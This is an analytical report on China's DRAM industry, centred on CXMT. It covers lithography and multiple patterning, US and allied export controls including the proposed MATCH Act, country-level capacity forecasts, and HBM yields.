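Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask and the coating, and can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines.

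The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture can't exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners raise it to 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The theoretical resolution limit is then 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, and in practice the machines reach about 38.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the whole light path must be in a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML, the only company that makes EUV scanners, generates the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The standard machine has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the much shorter wavelength more than compensates for that. In practice, the machine prints half-pitches of about 13 nanometres in one exposure.

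### Multiple patterning

The features on CXMT's G4 chips measure 16 nanometres, less than half the smallest size an immersion scanner can print in a single exposure. Chipmakers produce features this small with multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser steps.

For regular lines, such as those in a memory array, the fab usually starts by printing lines farther apart than the final pattern requires. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film off all the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line. Next it dissolves the original lines. Two walls replace each line, so the pattern is twice as dense. Repeating the procedure on the walls makes it four times as dense.

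One round halves the 38-nanometre limit to 19 nanometres, which isn't enough for G4. Two rounds take it to 9.5 nanometres, which is fine enough for G4 and for the 12.5 to 13.1 nanometres of the leaders' 1b chips. In principle, CXMT could therefore go two generations further with the technique it already needs for G4.

Multiple patterning makes the manufacturing process longer and more delicate. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and the fab has to expose the wafer again to remove unwanted sections of the lines. Irregular patterns are harder, because the fab may have to split them across several masks and print each in the gaps left by the last, where a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin a die.

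Extra exposures take scanner time, so the same machines can process fewer wafers. Each added step can also introduce defects. If one die in a thousand failed at each step, 100 more steps would ruin about 10% of the dies.

A single EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures and the steps between them. Even so, DRAM makers use EUV for only a few of a chip's layers, and they adopted it at very different times:

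| Node | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x and 1y | DUV, apart from EUV trials | DUV | DUV |
| 1z | Versions with and without EUV | DUV | DUV |
| 1a | EUV | EUV | DUV |
| 1b | EUV | EUV | DUV |
| 1c | EUV | EUV | EUV |

Micron made 1α and 1β with DUV alone and first used EUV in production on 1γ. Its 1β chip has nearly twice the density of CXMT's G4, so the lack of EUV can't by itself explain why CXMT gets so much less memory from a wafer today. But Micron had decades more experience and unrestricted access to the newest immersion scanners and to the etching, deposition and measuring machines that multiple patterning depends on.

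Citrini forecasts that CXMT will mass-produce DRAM on a 1c node without EUV, which no DRAM maker has done. According to Tom's Hardware, Citrini expects CXMT to process 400,000 wafers a month on 1a, 400,000 on 1b and 150,000 on 1c in 2030. At the wafer densities estimated earlier, that mix would average about 3.3 terabytes per wafer before yield losses, 70% more than G4. If CXMT never managed 1c and ran those 150,000 wafers on 1b, the average would fall by only about 5%. The forecast depends far more on CXMT being able to keep buying immersion scanners than on it ever getting EUV.

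### G6 and the 4F² cell

CXMT can also fit more bits on a wafer without finer lines by rearranging the cell. Its sixth generation, G6, is to do this with a 4F² layout and upright transistors.

F is the half-pitch. Lines and gaps of equal width repeat every 2F, so where two sets of lines cross, each crossing occupies a 2F by 2F square, or 4F². A single layer can hold at most one cell per crossing.

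Today's 6F² cell measures 3F by 2F. The transistor's contacts with the bitline and the capacitor are both on the silicon surface, so they need room side by side, even though the wordline between them is buried. In a 4F² cell, the transistor is a pillar with the bitline beneath it and the capacitor on top. Current flows vertically, and the wordline runs past or around the pillar to switch it. Because the parts are stacked, the cell needs no more area than the crossing of its wordline and bitline.

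The change makes the cell a third smaller at the same feature size (F), which would bring CXMT's G4 cell down to the size of Micron's 1β cell. CXMT has an obvious reason to want this, because it can't buy the EUV machines used to print smaller features.

The gain for a whole chip would be smaller, because cells cover only about half of the G4 die. Shrinking them by a third without changing the other circuits would reduce the die from 67 to about 55.5 square millimetres. A wafer would then hold about 1,180 dies, 21% more than now but still far fewer than the 1,812 on a 1β wafer. To increase the gain from the layout, chipmakers have proposed building the surrounding circuits on a separate wafer and bonding the two together. Each finished wafer would then require two wafer starts, making comparisons of capacity in wafers even less useful than they are today.

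An upright transistor stands on a bitline, so its body doesn't connect to the silicon of the wafer as it would in an ordinary cell. Stray charge that would otherwise drain away builds up and makes the transistor leak, so the cell loses its bit sooner. The fab also has to form the bitline underneath the transistors, where it is hard to reach, and fit the capacitors closer together. The step from 6F² to 4F² can happen only once. After that, a DRAM maker has to go back to printing finer lines or start stacking layers of cells.

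CXMT said at the end of October that it had finished verifying engineering samples of a DRAM product built on its sixth-generation (G6) platform. That is progress, but it shows only that the chip works. The one-sentence announcement gave no density, yield or production date, and it didn't describe the cell, so it's unclear whether the samples have the new layout. Most of CXMT's 2026 output is still two generations older. G6 is unlikely to affect CXMT's production before 2028, although it could matter a great deal to Citrini's forecast for 2030.

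### The controls already in force

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each control exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* outlines the American and Dutch rules. The United States restricts sales to China of certain equipment for advanced processors, DRAM and flash memory, and applies stricter licensing rules to particular companies and fabs. The Netherlands bars ASML from selling EUV systems to China.

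The American rules date from October 2022 and originally covered Chinese fabs making DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The US government has since replaced the half-pitch test with one based on cell area and bit density. The rules also restrict what American engineers can do for such fabs, so they affect maintenance as well as sales.

Since September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards, which align patterns more precisely than earlier models. A year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Japan, home to Nikon and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

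A licence requirement still allows approved sales, and China remains one of ASML's largest markets. It should provide about 20% of the company's revenue in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). CXMT's expansion since 2022 shows how much a DRAM maker could grow under these rules.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill that would go much further, would end sales of all immersion DUV scanners to any buyer in China, as introduced in April. The only exception is for fabs there that foreign companies already own and run, so Samsung and SK hynix could keep equipping theirs.

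The bill also names CXMT and would place a second set of restrictions on it. It would block exports to any CXMT fab, and servicing there, for all items subject to American export law, including machines for etching, deposition and measurement. The restrictions would extend to subsidiaries, joint ventures and companies that have technology-transfer agreements with CXMT. They would therefore cover the fabs that CXMT controls but mostly doesn't own, and probably any smaller Chinese maker that takes CXMT's technology.

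Since ASML and Nikon aren't American, the bill sets a timetable for their governments:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US diplomats start pressing allies to adopt matching controls |
| 60 days | US agencies list the equipment and fabs covered |
| 150 days | The United States applies the controls to its own equipment and certifies whether each ally has matched them |
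| Up to 240 days | Final deadline for an ally that gets the one-time extension |

If an ally doesn't comply, Washington would apply the controls to that country's machines itself, on the legal basis that they contain American technology. The bill covers foreign products with any American content, and even those whose only American link is a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American tools, so it would apply to nearly all modern machines.

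An ally can get the extension only if it is already taking concrete steps to comply. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no later president could lift the controls alone, because they would be in a statute.

A ban on servicing may matter more than a ban on sales, because it could shrink the capacity CXMT already has, whereas a sales ban would limit how much it could grow. The bill's definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A scanner has to place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below, and ASML's engineers and spare parts help keep it that accurate.

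Congress has changed the bill since April. An amendment removed cryogenic etching machines from the countrywide ban, leaving immersion lithography machines as the only equipment it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Negotiators also softened the servicing rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

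The original bill also required licences, but it required officials to refuse them. The change will do little for CXMT unless the new wording drops that instruction and so lets each administration decide how much servicing to allow.

### Where the bill stood in early December

AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. It hasn't passed either chamber on its own, but its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, described that plan in July, along with two other bills on AI chips. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three.

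Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico, also reports the endorsement. On 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that Congress was still working the MATCH Act into the defence package and expected a final vote before the year-end recess. The White House had told European officials only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

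### The arguments over the Act

The bill's sponsors argue that today's controls leave a gap. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that allied companies supply machines and servicing that American firms aren't allowed to sell, and that Chinese chipmakers get around restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China couldn't make its own chips without these machines and probably wouldn't be able to for years. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Mast to attack the bill, but the quotation fairly summarizes why its supporters think it would work.

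The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the United States shouldn't set export policy for Dutch companies, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to apply it, but the April text gives US officials little room to agree. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in December, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed.

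Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML similarly argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

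IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, which is half of China's current share of its sales. The loss may be smaller than China's share because other chipmakers would buy some of the machines China couldn't. Scanners are scarce, so Micron could be one of those buyers, in which case a ban would help it expand while holding CXMT back.

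The company's argument is still worth taking seriously because @lithos_graphein, an engineer, reaches much the same conclusion. The engineer argues that selling China some immersion scanners keeps Chinese rivals out of the market, since fabs prefer a proven machine. Cutting off service would also let Chinese toolmakers take apart 350 ASML scanners and get operating data that even the fabs using them can't see today.

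The market argument is the stronger of the two. A new toolmaker needs customers who will tolerate its early failures, and a ban would force Chinese fabs to be those customers. Taking a scanner apart is of limited use because an engineer can know what a lens looks like and still be unable to polish one to the same accuracy. The engineer's concern about servicing would largely disappear if Washington granted the licences in the softened version.

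Neither argument addresses the part of the April bill that would treat every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment as a restricted company, cutting those makers off from foreign parts. A Chinese scanner maker would therefore lose some of its suppliers even as it gained a captive market.

### China's own scanners

Two Chinese groups, Shanghai-based SMEE and the newer SiCarrier, are developing immersion scanners for sale. SiCarrier is working with a company called Yuliangsheng. Citrini expects SMEE to finish testing with customers and begin volume production in late 2026 or early 2027, and SiCarrier to have a production-ready machine in 2028. It therefore assumes that a shortage of scanners won't limit Chinese production after 2028, at least for older processors and DRAM.

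Tom's Hardware considers this too optimistic and doesn't expect Chinese scanners to produce meaningful amounts of DRAM before the early 2030s. In July it pointed out that neither group had delivered a commercial immersion system. Both still have to learn to build the machines in quantity, and DRAM makers have to learn to use them well. Its article on the MATCH Act adds that nobody had confirmed that SMEE's immersion model, the SSA/800-10W, was being used in production. In late November @lithos_graphein still considered a Chinese equivalent of ASML's better immersion scanners a distant prospect and rejected estimates that China would have one by 2030.

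The engineer's main evidence is Nikon. According to the engineer, Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs because each fab tunes its whole process to the machines it already has. This is good evidence of how fabs behave when they can choose their machines. If the MATCH Act took ASML's machines away, a Chinese fab would have no better option than SMEE, however inconvenient the change.

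Tom's Hardware's date still looks more realistic for scanners that could handle all of a DRAM fab's lithography. Starting volume production means only that SMEE has begun shipping machines, and Citrini allows about two years between that point and the end of the shortage. In that time, SMEE would have to match a supply that ASML built up over decades.

Less capable scanners could be useful earlier, though. A DRAM chip has many layers with fairly coarse patterns, and a fab could print those on Chinese scanners and save its ASML scanners for the finest layers. If Chinese scanners did a fifth of the exposures, the ASML scanners could handle 25% more wafers. Both forecasts leave out this combined use, which is probably how Chinese scanners would first affect CXMT's capacity.

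### Effects on the capacity forecasts

None of this should change the forecast for December 2026, since the Act's restrictions on allied equipment could not take effect before spring 2027.

After that, CXMT's expansion depends heavily on the bill. If it became law on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the longest extension on 28 August. The table below uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the case without a ban. The other cases assume that CXMT expands at the forecast pace until the ban takes effect and then adds no capacity. Micron reaches 590,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 in every case.

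| Outcome | CXMT, end of 2027 | CXMT, end of 2028 | Relative to Micron, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 420,000 | 500,000 | 85% |
| Sales ban from the end of August 2027 | 397,000 | 397,000 | 67% |
| Sales ban from the end of May 2027 | 380,000 | 380,000 | 64% |
| The May ban, with Chinese scanners doing a fifth of exposures by the end of 2028 | 380,000 | 475,000 | 81% |
| The May ban, with a tenth of capacity lost to poor servicing | 342,000 | 342,000 | 58% |

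These figures are rough, and the most doubtful assumption is that CXMT wouldn't stockpile scanners. It has the money to buy every scanner on offer, and the bill requires officials to report on how they are preventing stockpiling before they grant an extension. Machines delivered by May would take months to install, so capacity would keep rising after sales stopped. But ASML can't build many extra scanners in five months, and the Dutch government would have to license them.

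The loss from poor servicing is the hardest to estimate, and a tenth is only an illustration. CXMT could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, or find its own engineers to maintain them. If it lost a quarter of its capacity rather than a tenth, it would have about 285,000 wafers a month, not much more than it had at the end of 2025.

With a fixed number of scanners, CXMT would also have to choose between making more wafers and making denser ones. Suppose G5 fits 28% more bits on a wafer than G4 but needs 10% more exposures. Converting every line from G4 to G5 would cut the number of wafers by 9% but raise memory output by about 16% if yields held up, so CXMT would probably convert.

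Without a ban, CXMT could keep buying scanners from ASML and would need SMEE less, so Tom's Hardware's doubts about Chinese scanners would matter mainly if ASML couldn't supply enough machines. With a ban, CXMT's growth would depend on Chinese scanners. If Citrini is right about them, the Act would delay CXMT by a year or two, though CXMT would then have to add several hundred thousand wafers a month in 2029 and 2030 to reach Citrini's forecast of 950,000. If Tom's Hardware is right, CXMT could enter the 2030s with around 400,000 wafers a month, less than half of that forecast.

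## China as the second-largest DRAM-producing country

Citrini forecasts that China will rank second among DRAM-producing countries. CXMT itself would still be behind both South Korean makers in 2030, with 950,000 wafers a month compared with 1.18 million for SK hynix and between 1.14 million and 1.45 million for Samsung.

CXMT could come very close to SK hynix, though. SK hynix has told suppliers it is aiming for roughly 1 million wafers a month by 2030 or 2031, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026). The company has about 550,000 now and expects another 360,000 from a new site in Yongin and 80,000 from a fab in Cheongju, for a total of 990,000. Citrini's figure is 190,000 higher, and it isn't clear where the extra capacity would be.

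China's total depends on three much smaller companies as well as CXMT. Its rank also depends on whether fabs count towards the country they are in or their owner's country.

### What China's totals include

In its article on the forecast, Tom's Hardware gives two totals for China: 600,000 wafers a month in the coming years and 1.41 million in 2030. In thousands of wafers a month, they break down like this:

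| Maker | Coming years | 2030 | State of the plants in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 350 | 950 | Three fabs running, with about 300 in August |
| Swaysure | 140 | 140 | Fab built in Shenzhen; a line is reportedly running, output unknown |
| JHICC | 60 | 120 | Cleanroom built in Jinjiang, mostly empty; small output |
| YMTC and its subsidiary XMC | 50 | 200 | Samples only; new Wuhan plant due to start production in 2027 |
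| Total | 600 | 1,410 | |

The 600,000 total combines figures for different dates. CXMT's 350,000 is for December 2026, but the other plants would reach their figures later, when CXMT should have well over 350,000. For the end of 2026, Citrini counts only CXMT's 350,000 and YMTC's 50,000, or 400,000 in all.

Even Citrini's figure of 50,000 wafers a month for YMTC looks early. KrASIA reports that YMTC is building its third plant in Wuhan and has decided to use half of it for DRAM, with production starting in 2027. The plant will eventually handle 100,000 wafers a month, according to Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026), and Citrini probably got its figure by halving that number.

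An estimate that DIGITIMES cited in April also suggests that YMTC will add little DRAM capacity in 2026. It forecasts that China's memory capacity will grow by up to 140,000 wafers a month during the year. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT alone to add 85,000, leaving at most 55,000 for all other Chinese memory makers, apparently including flash makers. New lines also take nine to twelve months to reach full output. China's own DRAM capacity will therefore probably end the year closer to 350,000 wafers a month than 400,000, with nearly all of it at CXMT.

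The 2030 total depends mostly on CXMT, which would have to grow much faster than other analysts expect. CXMT reportedly plans to double its capacity by 2030. If it reached only the 640,000 that plan implies, and the other three met Citrini's figures, China would have 1.1 million.

The figure of 200,000 wafers a month for YMTC is also ambitious. YMTC plans three new fabs with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month each, and all three are to make some DRAM. If half of each fab's capacity went to DRAM, as it will at the first, the three would produce only 150,000 DRAM wafers a month.

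### YMTC, Swaysure and JHICC

In May 2026, CXMT was still widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM, according to SemiWiki's *Founded in 2016, CXMT is widely regarded as China’s only domestic DRAM*. The other three are all on the US Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them.

YMTC has the best chance of becoming a large DRAM producer. It already runs two flash fabs with a combined capacity of about 200,000 wafers a month, so it knows how to operate a big memory plant. Apple had tested its flash for use in iPhones before Washington blacklisted the company in 2022. Three people told Nikkei Asia that YMTC has since largely got around the limits on its equipment by making chips with less advanced machines. YMTC still has to learn to make DRAM's tall capacitors, which its flash experience doesn't cover. By April it had sent samples of low-power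 DRAM to customers and was waiting for their feedback before deciding what to produce.

Deng and Pan reported in 2022 that a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen had set up Swaysure that March with registered capital of $747 million. The company had hired Yukio Sakamoto, who was running the Japanese DRAM maker Elpida when it went bankrupt in 2012. The US government blacklisted Swaysure in December 2024, according to KrASIA's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron*.

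Most of the recent news about Swaysure concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* recounts that in 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a Huawei chip production line and linked the site to Swaysure. Huawei denies running a hidden network of fabs. In July 2026 an account on X claimed that Huawei, Swaysure and the government were setting up a DRAM plant with capacity for 140,000 wafers a month. According to tbreak, the same leak mentioned a strategist from Elpida, which sounds like a reference to Sakamoto's appointment four years earlier.

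Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes the technology site XDA Developers, which found that the 140,000-wafer capacity figure had circulated before and that public records show a Swaysure line already operating. Neither finding shows how many wafers the line processes. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* calls 140,000 the planned capacity, which is the safest reading.

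Swaysure's wafers may also hold very little memory. According to the leak, the plant would start with 28-nanometre DRAM, while the features on CXMT's G4 chips measure 16 nanometres. If the two numbers measure the same thing and the cells have the same layout, each Swaysure cell would take up about three times the area:

(28 ÷ 16)² ≈ 3.1

Swaysure's 140,000 wafers would then hold about as much memory as 46,000 of CXMT's.

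JHICC, based in Fujian province, has been on Washington's blacklist since 2018, the longest of the three. Sources told Nikkei Asia that it had been making small batches of lower-grade DRAM for consumer electronics with Huawei's help. DIGITIMES also described its production lines as active in May 2025. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that JHICC was working on HBM2, an old generation of HBM, using mature manufacturing processes, and was still at an early stage of verification.

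The consultant Jost Wübbeke argues in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* (2026) that JHICC has made little progress because sanctions, intellectual property disputes and poor access to foreign partners have largely halted its development, and that it lacks customers. Finding customers should be easier in a shortage, when buyers will try suppliers they would normally ignore, but the other problems are still serious. The machines for JHICC's first 60,000 wafers a month are due only around the end of 2026, and start-up takes nine to twelve months, so it would reach that capacity in late 2027 at the earliest.

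### Pressure on CXMT to share its technology

According to Tom's Hardware, Citrini believes the Chinese government is pushing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with JHICC, Swaysure and XMC to ease domestic shortages. Citrini therefore expects more from these three companies than their records suggest. With a process like G4, Swaysure could get roughly three times as much memory from each wafer as with a 28-nanometre process.

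There is little independent evidence for this. DriversCloud's *China's CXMT is closing in on the three DRAM giants* describes the same research, but in its milder version the government is "encouraging" CXMT to share. It also gives a different motive, which is to keep CXMT from getting too far ahead of other Chinese makers.

The closest thing to separate support is an earlier Tom's Hardware report that YMTC was exploring a partnership with CXMT to make HBM. Notebookcheck also mentions that the two might develop DRAM together. These reports don't show that the government is forcing CXMT to help anyone, since CXMT could want such a partnership for its own reasons. But Nikkei Asia's sources said that YMTC had spent more than two years developing its own DRAM and had finished the work, which would reduce its need for CXMT's process.

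The Chinese government could put pressure on CXMT. State-owned investors hold between 25% and 45% of the company, depending on how one classifies its largest shareholder. Wang and colleagues regard CXMT as a strategic asset for Beijing, and they already assume in their forecasts that officials will get it to make more HBM than it would choose to.

However, the state's interests are divided among local governments. Hefei and its province kept CXMT going through years of losses, while Swaysure belongs to Shenzhen and JHICC is in Fujian. If CXMT shared with them, Hefei's investment would help other cities' companies. New competitors would do CXMT little harm now, because it can sell everything it makes, but they would make the next slump worse.

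CXMT has other reasons to resist. It needs its experienced engineers for its own new fabs, and documents alone would probably not raise another company's yields. It licenses some of its patents from Polaris, which may limit what it can pass on. Helping three blacklisted companies would also strengthen the argument in Washington for tougher restrictions on CXMT.

Some sharing seems likely, particularly with YMTC, which has the skills to use what it receives. Citrini's figures for JHICC and Swaysure require much more sharing, and a transfer that began now would probably add little memory before 2028.

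### Counting by ownership

Citrini's figures count capacity by the owner's home country. At the end of 2026, South Korea would have 1.31 million wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, and the United States would have 375,000 from Micron. China would have 400,000 if YMTC's DRAM lines are running and 350,000 if they aren't. It would therefore rank second only if YMTC's plant is running by then, but the plant was not due to start production until 2027.

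Taiwan comes fourth. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* lists three Taiwanese DRAM makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, with one fab each. SemiAnalysis's figures imply a world total of about 2.04 million wafers a month at the end of 2025, of which the four largest companies had 1.86 million. That leaves about 180,000 for all other companies. The total comes from a rounded percentage, so the remainder could be from 100,000 to 260,000, but even 260,000 is well below Micron's capacity.

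The contest for second place should stay close for several years. SemiAnalysis's forecasts put Micron's capacity 55,000 wafers a month above CXMT's at the end of 2027 and 90,000 above it at the end of 2028. Smaller Chinese makers would have to make up the difference. YMTC's 50,000 would fall just short in 2027, but adding JHICC's first 60,000 would put China ahead of Micron in both years, though by only 20,000 in 2028.

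If Citrini is right, China would be far ahead of the United States by 2030, with a capacity of 1.41 million wafers a month. TweakTown bases China's second-place ranking on that total. Counterpoint Research reports slower growth for CXMT, which makes the result much less certain. CXMT would then have about 640,000 wafers a month in 2030, and Micron would have 820,000 if it kept adding 115,000 a year after 2028. To match Micron, China would need 180,000 from its smaller makers, or about 40% of what Citrini expects from them.

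### Counting by location

China's position is much stronger when fabs are counted by location, because SK hynix makes a large part of its DRAM in Wuxi. TrendForce puts the Wuxi fab at around 200,000 wafers a month. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) gives 180,000 to 190,000, or 30% to 40% of the company's DRAM output. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND flash (TrendForce, 2026), so it doesn't affect the DRAM ranking.

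*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) counts the Korean companies' plants as part of China's memory output, but Citrini leaves them out. Citrini's totals are therefore based on who owns the plants, at least for China.

Counting by location also divides Micron's DRAM capacity among countries. Most of it was in Taiwan in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines Following Major Earthquake*, with the rest in Japan and the United States. The exact split isn't public, so the two-thirds share for Taiwan in the table is an assumption. The table also uses the estimate of 180,000 for the Taiwanese makers.

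| Thousand wafers a month, end of 2026 | By ownership | By location |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,310 | 1,110 |
| China | 350–400 | 550–600 |
| Taiwan | about 180 | about 430 |
| United States and Japan together | 375 | about 125 |

When DRAM capacity is counted by location, China ranks second even without YMTC. Taiwan could match it only if nearly all of Micron's DRAM capacity were there. China may have been second by the end of 2025, when CXMT and Wuxi together had capacity for about 455,000 wafers a month, compared with perhaps 420,000 in Taiwan.

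Micron's expansion is less likely to lower China's rank because it is spread over several countries. In Taiwan, Micron bought a site in Tongluo, and TrendForce (2026) expects the first phase there to add more than 10% to the company's global capacity in the second half of 2027. That is about 38,000 wafers a month, based on Citrini's figure for Micron. In Japan, Micron won't start installing equipment in its expanded Hiroshima fab until the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Micron Breaks Ground on Hiroshima Fab Expansion* (2026).

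By Citrini's figure of 400,000 wafers a month for this year, China is well behind Japan, Taiwan and the United States combined. Those three have about 555,000 at the end of 2026, counting all of Micron and the Taiwanese makers. Tom's Hardware wrote that 600,000 would put China ahead of the three combined, but that figure includes fabs that won't be ready until later, when Micron will have grown too.

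Counting DRAM capacity by location is useful for judging how a local disaster could affect supply. For example, an earthquake in April 2024 shut down production at both Micron and Nanya in Taiwan, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan earthquake spares DRAM and foundry production*. Counting by ownership is more useful for judging who decides where to build the next fab and who keeps the profits. It suits the forecast better because the forecast is about the rise of Chinese DRAM companies.

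### South Korea's lead

China would be well behind South Korea by either method. Citrini's company forecasts put South Korea at 2.32 million to 2.63 million wafers a month in 2030, so China's 1.41 million would be 54% to 61% as much. If Wuxi stayed at 200,000 and were counted as Chinese capacity, China would have 1.61 million and South Korea 2.12 million to 2.43 million, which would put China at 66% to 76% of South Korea's capacity.

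Comparing countries by memory output has a larger effect on the ranking for second place. At the end of 2026, CXMT's wafers should provide only about half as much memory as Micron's. By ownership, that puts the United States clearly second and China third, and adding YMTC's 50,000 wafers couldn't close the gap.

Counting fabs by location, China probably also ranks second when DRAM output is measured in bytes rather than wafers, but nearly half of that output would come from SK hynix. About 90% of production at SK hynix's Wuxi fab is now on the 1a node, a generation ahead of CXMT's G4. If each Wuxi wafer holds as much memory as a Micron 1α wafer and 90% of the dies work, the fab's 190,000 wafers a month would provide about 0.43 exabytes, compared with the 0.51 exabytes that CXMT should get from 350,000 wafers.

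## High-bandwidth memory and China's AI chips

CXMT could end 2026 with more than 90% of Micron's wafer capacity and still make only about 4% to 8% as much HBM. CXMT uses a much smaller share of its wafers for HBM than Micron does, and SemiAnalysis estimates that about three-quarters of the HBM it makes doesn't work. Wafer capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much memory CXMT can supply for China's AI chips.

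### Building a stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies stacked on a base die, a chip that handles data moving between them and the processor. The fab makes the DRAM dies on ordinary wafers, but also etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias.

The manufacturer tests the dies, attaches the wafer to a temporary support and grinds away its back until the ends of the copper show. This thins a 300 mm wafer from about 775 micrometres to a few tens of micrometres. The manufacturer then cuts out the good dies and stacks them, with solder bumps joining the vias of each die to those of the next.

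Manufacturers have two main ways to bond the layers. In one, a machine presses and heats each die in turn, with an insulating film between the layers. In the other, which SK hynix uses, the manufacturer melts all the solder in a single heating step and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Wang and colleagues say it is still debatable which method CXMT uses. Finally, a packaging company puts the finished stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring.

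Dies this thin can warp or crack, heat puts them under stress, and some bumps fail to join. One bad layer can ruin a stack along with all the good dies in it, which is why makers test dies before stacking them. If only 35% of dies worked and a maker stacked eight of them untested, all eight would work in about one stack in 4,400:

0.35⁸ ≈ 0.0002

### CXMT's HBM yields

Wang and colleagues do assume a yield of 35% for the dies in CXMT's eight-high HBM3, and 70% for stacking. Together these give:

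0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%

CXMT's ordinary memory does much better. DIGITIMES cites Chinese reports that its DDR5 yields have passed 80%.

The larger size of HBM dies explains only part of the drop in yield. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* says an HBM3 die is three or four times as large as a commodity DDR5 die. Three times SK hynix's 38 mm² DDR5 die is 114 mm², which fits the usual HBM stack footprint of roughly 11 mm by 11 mm. At a defect density that gives CXMT's 67 mm² DDR5 die a yield of 80%, a 114 mm² die would yield about 68%. The rest of the drop to 35% probably comes from making the vias and from the higher performance required of each HBM cell.

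Yield falls as stacks get taller. A 70% stacking yield over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. At the same rate, a 12-high stack would have a stacking yield of 59% and an overall yield of about 20%.

CXMT's yields for the newer HBM3E seem similar to those for HBM3. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports HBM3E yields of 20% to 30% for CXMT and around 70% for SK hynix, citing two unnamed people. Wang and colleagues had expected HBM3E to have lower yields than HBM3, so CXMT may have made more progress than they assumed. But the 20% to 30% might be the yield for the dies alone, before stacking. If so, a 70% stacking yield would reduce the overall yield to between 14% and 21%.

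### How many wafers go to HBM

SemiAnalysis expects HBM to take a growing share of CXMT's capacity:

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | CXMT's total capacity | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

By 2028 CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1% in 2025.

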